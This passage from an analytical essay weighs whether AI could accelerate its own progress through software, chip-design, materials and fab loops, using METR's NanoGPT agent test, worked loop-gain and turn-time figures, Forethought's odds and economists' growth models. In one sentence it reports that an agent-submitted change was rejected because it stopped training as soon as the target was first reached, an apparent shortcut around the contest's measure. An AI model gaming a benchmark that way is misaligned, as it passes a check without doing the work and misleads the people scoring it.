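METR then gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. It calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people start to achieve more than the AI for the same money.

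GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not make training faster, and their apparent gains were random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, with expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target.

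In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview made some training code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Mythos Preview is a different model, but much of the contrast with the NanoGPT result probably comes from the starting code. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the code can still be improved, and the NanoGPT volunteers had already spent almost two years improving theirs. An AI company's main training code has presumably also had a lot of attention, so a gain of 1 or 2 per cent is a better guide than a factor of 52 to what an agent would add there.

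METR's estimate has weaknesses too. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if one per cent costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. METR counted computing costs for the agents but not for people, though including them would raise the human cost by less than a tenth. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that METR left out the newest models and tested AI only working alone, although most researchers use it as a tool. The test is therefore good evidence that more agents add little progress on a well-explored problem, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps people working on such a problem.

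### Does the skill carry over to laboratories and fabs?

To speed up the longer loop, AI also has to be good at chip design, process engineering and chemistry. Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science, but it gives no measurement of this.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the software loop needs only narrow capabilities, and these can accelerate while broad ones don't. Suppose algorithms improve by 10 per cent in the first year, 20 per cent in the second and 40 per cent in the third. If each 1 per cent improvement raises a model's laboratory skill by 0.5 per cent in the first year, 0.25 per cent in the second and 0.125 per cent in the third, that skill grows by 5 per cent every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this could happen if broad skills need scarce data. Chipmaking seems a likely case, because much of what engineers know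 about failed recipes stays inside their companies.

The skill should carry over best to chip design, and AlphaEvolve has already improved both Google's training code and a circuit in Google's chips.

METR describes agents as better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Process engineering showed the reverse pattern in Lam Research's etching contest, where engineers did better at the start and algorithms did better at fine-tuning. The comparison is loose because those algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, not language models. Still, an AI company that learned from its own research when to hand work to an agent might misjudge the timing in a fab. Testing an idea also costs much more on a real wafer than in NanoGPT, where a run takes under two minutes.

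AI agents' scores on scientific tasks are rising quickly. R&D World reports Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests them on scientific research tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6 per cent, compared with 24.7 per cent for Fable 5 and 22.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard errors are 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the jump is too large to be chance. It is good evidence that recent progress isn't confined to AI research. But agents do these tasks on a computer, and a higher score doesn't show how many more useful materials a laboratory would find.

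Swapping the language model did not clearly improve results in the Qumus and mask-correction tests, which are closer to the physical links in the loop. However, those tasks may be too easy or too specialised to show what a better model can do.

A fairer test would give one laboratory two models several ECI points apart, with the same furnace hours and budget for each, and count the useful materials each model helped to find. Repeating the test on a harder problem would show whether the benefit of better AI grows or shrinks as the easy discoveries run out. No laboratory seems to have published a test like this, so the effect of better AI on materials research is even less certain than the 9 per cent figure for AI research.

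## How long one full turn takes, worked with numbers

The loop gain determines whether an improvement grows or shrinks with each turn of the loop, and the turn time determines how soon anyone notices. A loop's gain doesn't determine its speed, so an assessor has to estimate gain and turn time separately.

### A strong loop can trail a weak one for years

Suppose a one-off improvement makes AI research 10 per cent more productive, and nothing else changes. (All the figures here are invented.) If the loop gain is 0.6, the first turn of the loop adds a further 6 per cent, the second 3.6 and the third 2.2. The additions shrink, and the total approaches 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 per cent. If the gain is 1.2, the first three turns add 12, 14.4 and 17.3 per cent, and the total grows without limit.

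Adding percentages like this is an approximation. Compounding them would give 27 per cent instead of 25, and the error grows with the percentages.

Now suppose the weak loop takes six months per turn and the strong one takes five years:

| Years after the improvement | Total with a gain of 0.6 and six-month turns | Total with a gain of 1.2 and five-year turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
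| 3 | 24% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 22% |
| 10 | 25% | 36% |
| 20 | 25% | 74% |

The weak loop stays ahead until year ten. In year three its total is 24 per cent against the strong loop's 10, so someone comparing them then could easily conclude that the strong loop was not working.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates strength from speed in the same way. In his model, better AI raises research productivity only after a delay. The delay has no effect on whether the gain is above one, but it limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow. However quickly researchers work, the yearly growth rate can't exceed

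ln(loop gain) / turn time.

With a gain of 1.2, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double if a turn takes six months, and at least 19 years if a turn takes five years.

A loop with a gain below one isn't self-sustaining, but it can still make a large difference. Burtsev simulated AI progress towards two milestones. Without feedback, reaching them took 24 and 96 years. With weak feedback, where the gain always stayed below one, it took 21 and 74 years. When the gain rose slightly above one for a while and then fell back, it took 13 and 25 years. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast dates.

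### Turn times for four loops

Every turn that goes through chips ends with a fab making enough of the new chips to matter and an AI company training a model on them. Forethought estimates that making as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months. It bases this on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled roughly every year. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Training a leading model takes about three months, so the two steps together take 10 to 15 months.

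The table adds them to the lead times from earlier sections:

| Loop | What comes before the last two steps | One turn | Turns in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on the improvement (this loop needs training but no new chips) | 3 to 6 months | 20 to 40 |
| Chip design | 18 to 36 months of design, then about six months to make and test the first chips | 3 to 5 years | 2 to 3 |
| Materials to production | 4 to 12 years, going by Intel's new insulator | 5 to 13 years | 1 to 2 |
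| New fab | A little over two years in Tainan, or four and a half in Arizona | 3 to 6 years | 2 to 3 |

The six months for the first chips is a guess, and the upper figure for software is the delay Burtsev assumes. The lower figure for materials counts only the four years from Intel's first working transistors to volume production, which assumes that AI makes all the earlier work instantaneous.

On these figures, a new material can take longer to have an effect than a new fab, although Forethought expects the chip-production loop to have the longest delays. Forethought's delays for chip technology are also shorter than the ones here, because it counts only the time after a design is ready. If AI could design a chip instantly, a turn of the design loop would fall to 16 to 21 months. Forethought's figure is therefore reasonable for a future in which AI designs chips very quickly, but too short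 for 2026.

Forethought also argues that the slowest steps needn't set the pace, because AI will speed up the fast steps first and the resulting progress will then shorten the slow ones. That is plausible for design and some work on new processes, but less convincing for ageing tests, which are much harder to shorten.

### Better chips arrive late, and then gradually

The turn time is how long an improvement takes to start producing a return, but in chip research most of the return comes much later. With a β of 0.2, one per cent more research effort eventually makes chips 5 per cent better. In the first year, it raises their rate of improvement only from 35 to 35.35 per cent, so chips end the year about a third of a per cent better than they otherwise would. Half of the 5 per cent takes about ten years to arrive.

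Burtsev's equation can handle both kinds of slowness. If R is the loop gain, τ is the turn time in years and h is the yearly rate at which research gets harder, the effect of an early improvement grows at a rate λ that satisfies

λ + h = hR × e^(−λτ).

For chips, Bloom and colleagues' baseline puts h at 6.8 per cent a year. If chips improved ten times as fast, research would also get harder ten times as fast, and h would be 68 per cent. With a loop gain of 1.2, the effect would take this long to double:

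| Pace of chip progress | Six-month turns | Five-year turns |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 53 years | 71 years |
| Ten times faster | 7 years | 24 years |
| Unlimited | 2 years | 19 years |

At the historical pace of chip research, cutting the turn time from five years to six months makes little difference, because the research itself takes so long to build up an advantage. Turn time matters much more once AI has sped up that research. Research effort is therefore the more important limit when assessing the loop today, while fabs and tests matter more when forecasting an explosion.

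### One full turn in three cases

This calculation starts with one per cent more AI labour and traces the effect through chip research, including materials research, and back to AI.

AI labour raises chip research in proportion to the share of tasks that AI performs and to labour's share of the research budget. The extra research yields better chips, which provide more useful compute. The software loop then amplifies that compute. It can complete a dozen or more turns while the hardware loop completes one, so with the gain of 0.56 from the last section, each one per cent of extra compute eventually has the effect of 2.3 per cent.

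| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chip-research tasks that AI performs | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Labour's share of the research budget | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Eventual chip improvement from 1% more research | 2.6% | 5% | 7.3% |
| Useful compute from 1% better chips | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1% |
| Gain from these four steps | 0.03 | 0.23 | 1.53 |
| Gain of the software loop | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
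| Amplification by software | 1.25 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| **Loop gain** | **0.04** | **0.51** | **5.1** |
| Years before the return begins | 13 | 6 | 3 |

The figures for chip improvement come from Bloom and colleagues' data, and the low and middle figures for software are close to estimates based on Cunningham and colleagues' work. The other figures are assumptions. The turn times cover a range of cases, from one where most of the gain must come from new materials to one where most of it comes from design.

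In the middle case, a 10 per cent improvement in AI eventually leads to a further improvement of about 5 per cent, so the loop helps but doesn't sustain itself. The further improvement starts after six years and, at the historical pace of chip research, takes another ten years to reach half its full size.

To find out which assumption matters most, we can take the middle case and give one input at a time its high value:

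| Input raised to its high value | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI performs | 1.53 |
| Labour's share of the budget | 0.60 |
| Chip improvement from research | 0.75 |
| Useful compute from better chips | 0.68 |
| Gain of the software loop | 0.75 |

AI's share of the tasks is the only input that changes whether the loop sustains itself, which it starts to do when that share reaches about 20 per cent. In the high case, reducing AI's share to 5 per cent cuts the gain from 5.1 to 0.85, while reducing any other single input to its low value leaves the gain above one.

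This is partly because the share has the widest range in the table, a factor of six. That range seems fair, since nobody has published a measurement of how much chip or materials research AI performs. Combinations of the other inputs could also change the conclusion. If the software loop had a gain above one, the amplification would have no limit, and AI could keep accelerating without better chips.

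The calculation leaves out growth in the number of chips. In the middle case, the hardware route has a gain of 0.23 and would need 0.44 to cross the threshold. Spending revenue on more fabs could supply the remaining 0.21, but only as fast as the fabs are built.

It also assumes that laboratories and fabs can keep using extra research labour. If equipment stays fixed and the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment is 0.5, the gain falls below one even in the high case by the time research labour has grown about 15-fold. So a high gain today would be weak evidence of a long acceleration unless laboratories and toolmakers were also adding equipment quickly.

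### Forethought's odds, and the room left to improve

Forethought gives the best-known estimates of the odds that each loop would keep accelerating by itself. They apply once AI has fully automated the work in that loop, and they exclude the effects of regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

| Loop | Odds of acceleration | Room before physical limits | Time to use up that room |
|---|---|---|---|
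| Software | 50% | About a trillionfold | 25 years at threefold a year |
| Chip technology | 65% | About a millionfold | 46 years at 35% a year |
| Chip production | 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth | 17 years if output doubles every year |

The last column is a simple extrapolation, not a Forethought forecast. It uses recent rates of progress for software and chips and an assumed rate for production.

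Forethought puts the odds at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and at 90 per cent for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance of at least one passing on its own would be about 83 per cent for the first two and 97 per cent for all three. Forethought's lower figures are sensible because the loops can fail for the same reason. For example, all of them get weaker if smarter AI turns out to be little help with research.

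Davidson and colleagues explain the odds in a research note they call rough. They estimate r, the number of times a technology doubles when research effort doubles, and treat anything above one as acceleration. In software, estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for one class of problem-solving programs. After allowing for better capabilities and for limits on experiments, they settle on 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Odds of about even are reasonable given such a wide range.

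For chips, they start with an r of about 5 and multiply it by 0.6 to get 3, because thinking work is only part of hardware research. They double that to 6, because better chips also let companies train more capable models, then cut it to about 4, because the easiest improvements are made first. If 4 is right, odds of 65 per cent look cautious, but that caution is reasonable because the estimate includes little about laboratories and fabs.

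These odds are consistent with the middle case above, in which the loop falls short, because they apply after AI has taken over all of the thinking work in chip research, whereas the middle case has AI doing a tenth of it. Raising AI's share in the middle case from 10 to 100 per cent would bring the loop gain to 5.1, slightly above Forethought's 4.

The production loop has the highest odds because robots that could build chip factories and more robots would double their output each time their number doubled. Any improvement in the robots would then push r above one. The argument is strong if such robots exist, but Forethought's 80 per cent doesn't account for the chance that they are never built.

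Physical limits restrict how many turns the materials loop can complete. The hundredfold improvement that Forethought thinks possible with the current way of making chips would take 15 years at 35 per cent a year. At 5 to 13 years per turn, that leaves time for between one and three turns, and even a gain well above one can't compound much over three turns. Reaching the full millionfold would allow perhaps three to nine turns, but going by Burtsev's model, the gain would fall as the limit approached. Materials research could still supply a few very valuable advances, but a long chain of ever-faster ones looks unlikely unless the turn time falls a lot.

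The limit for software is the least certain of Forethought's three. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in learning. It then guesses that software could become another ten million times more efficient than the human brain. (Its summary gives a total ten times higher than the one in its main text.)

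How the loops would follow one another is also open. Forethought describes three scenarios it finds fairly plausible:

- In the gradual one, software and chip technology can't sustain acceleration, and AI speeds up only as robots build more factories.
- In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down, and hardware takes over later.
- In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking before progress slows.

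The evidence on materials fits the first two scenarios better than the rapid one, which requires AI to shorten construction, testing and customer approval. So far, AI has mainly sped up the stages before those.

### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues used the 2026 growth model behind the calibrated condition to simulate AI performing all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector. In that simulation, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years.

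In the growth condition, these shares give

1 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.33,

comfortably above the threshold of one. The total is sensitive to some assumptions and not to others:

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Half the weight on hardware research | 1.20 |
| No automation outside software | 1.00 |
| AI performs 65% of software research instead of all of it | 0.98 |
| Returns to software research of 0.6 instead of 1 | 0.93 |

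A return of 0.6 is within the Forethought note's range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the sign of the result depends on a number nobody knows precisely.

The speed depends heavily on compute. When AI performs all software research and β is 1, better software raises AI labour by exactly as much as it makes the next discovery harder, so the growth rate of software is proportional to the amount of compute. Software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate if compute stays fixed, and that rate doubles if compute doubles.

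Suppose software starts out improving threefold a year. It would then reach Forethought's limit of a trillionfold improvement in about four years if compute doubled every year, eight years if compute doubled every three years, and 25 years if compute didn't grow. These figures are illustrative and don't come from the paper's simulation, but they show how much a six-year explosion depends on the supply of chips. They also suggest that software could hit a physical limit before the model reached its singularity.

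The main objection is still that the simulation leaves out bottlenecks between tasks. Only fast enough automation could offset them, so the speed of automation matters as much as its level. The simulation also does not forecast when AI will perform all software research.

### Why some economists expect much less

The leading slow forecast is in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), who studied past automation in important sectors of the American economy. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

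Even so, they expect AI's effect to build up slowly, because production depends on weak links, tasks that nothing else can replace. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that, in their results, AI would make output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

One growth model leads to a singularity in six years and another to 4 per cent by 2040. A single assumption, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, can produce a gap of that kind. Suppose AI performs 5 per cent of the tasks in a sector and AI labour becomes a million times more plentiful, while everything else stays fixed. In Davidson and colleagues' formula, output doubles, because 1,000,000^0.05 is 2.0. If the elasticity is instead 0.5, output rises by only 5 per cent, and no amount of extra AI labour can raise it further.

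Further growth then requires AI to take over more tasks. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come later. His example is that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. That example is getting weaker as AI learns to plan research. A wafer run would be a better example for this loop, because it takes just as long whether a person or an AI plans it.

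The fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, "Moore's Law Everywhere", has economic growth rising to 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's blog post about a talk by Jones. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. The economy would double every 5.7 years at 13 per cent and every 2.6 years at 30 per cent. Even 13 per cent would be extraordinary for an advanced economy, so people who cite Jones as a sceptic should say which of his scenarios they mean.

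Other sceptics focus on AI companies. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because more agents and more compute bring more repetition and waste. The argument resembles Trammell's about limits on parallel research, and agents' small gains in the NanoGPT contest give it some support. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the bottlenecks "structural, not incidental" and doubts that faster model development will remove them. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, the entrepreneur Matthew Barnett points to shortages of data and compute.

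None of these brief objections includes an estimate of how much growth the bottleneck would still allow, so they are hard to compare with the formal models. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team list similar reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, experiments and compute. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming.

### The inputs behind the disagreement

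| Forecast | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' simulation | Singularity within six years of full software automation | Plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour |
| Forethought | 90% odds that all three loops together accelerate | AI and robots have already automated the work |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Software isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but the loop is getting stronger | How much better models speed up research |
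| Jones and Tonetti | Output 4% higher by 2040 | Weak links persist, and automation spreads slowly |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 | Automation comes early |
| Interconnects | Roughly linear progress | Waste rises with the number of agents |

Several of these forecasts could be right at once. Software progress may not sustain itself today, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, but could do so after full automation, which Forethought considers about as likely as not. AI research could also accelerate sharply while the wider economy grew slowly, because software companies have fewer weak links than fabs, hospitals or building sites.

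The disagreement is over two inputs: how easily AI labour can replace whatever is scarce, and how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti are pessimistic about both. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter but think fast automation could overcome them. Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones about how tightly growth will be constrained and expects automation sooner.

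For chips and materials, the pessimists have the better case on substitution, because AI can't replace a lithography machine and can replace a wafer run only when a simulation is good enough. The optimists have the better case on how fast automation will spread through computer-based work such as chip design, where AI agents have improved quickly. If both points hold, AI should speed up chip design well before it gets new materials into fabs faster.
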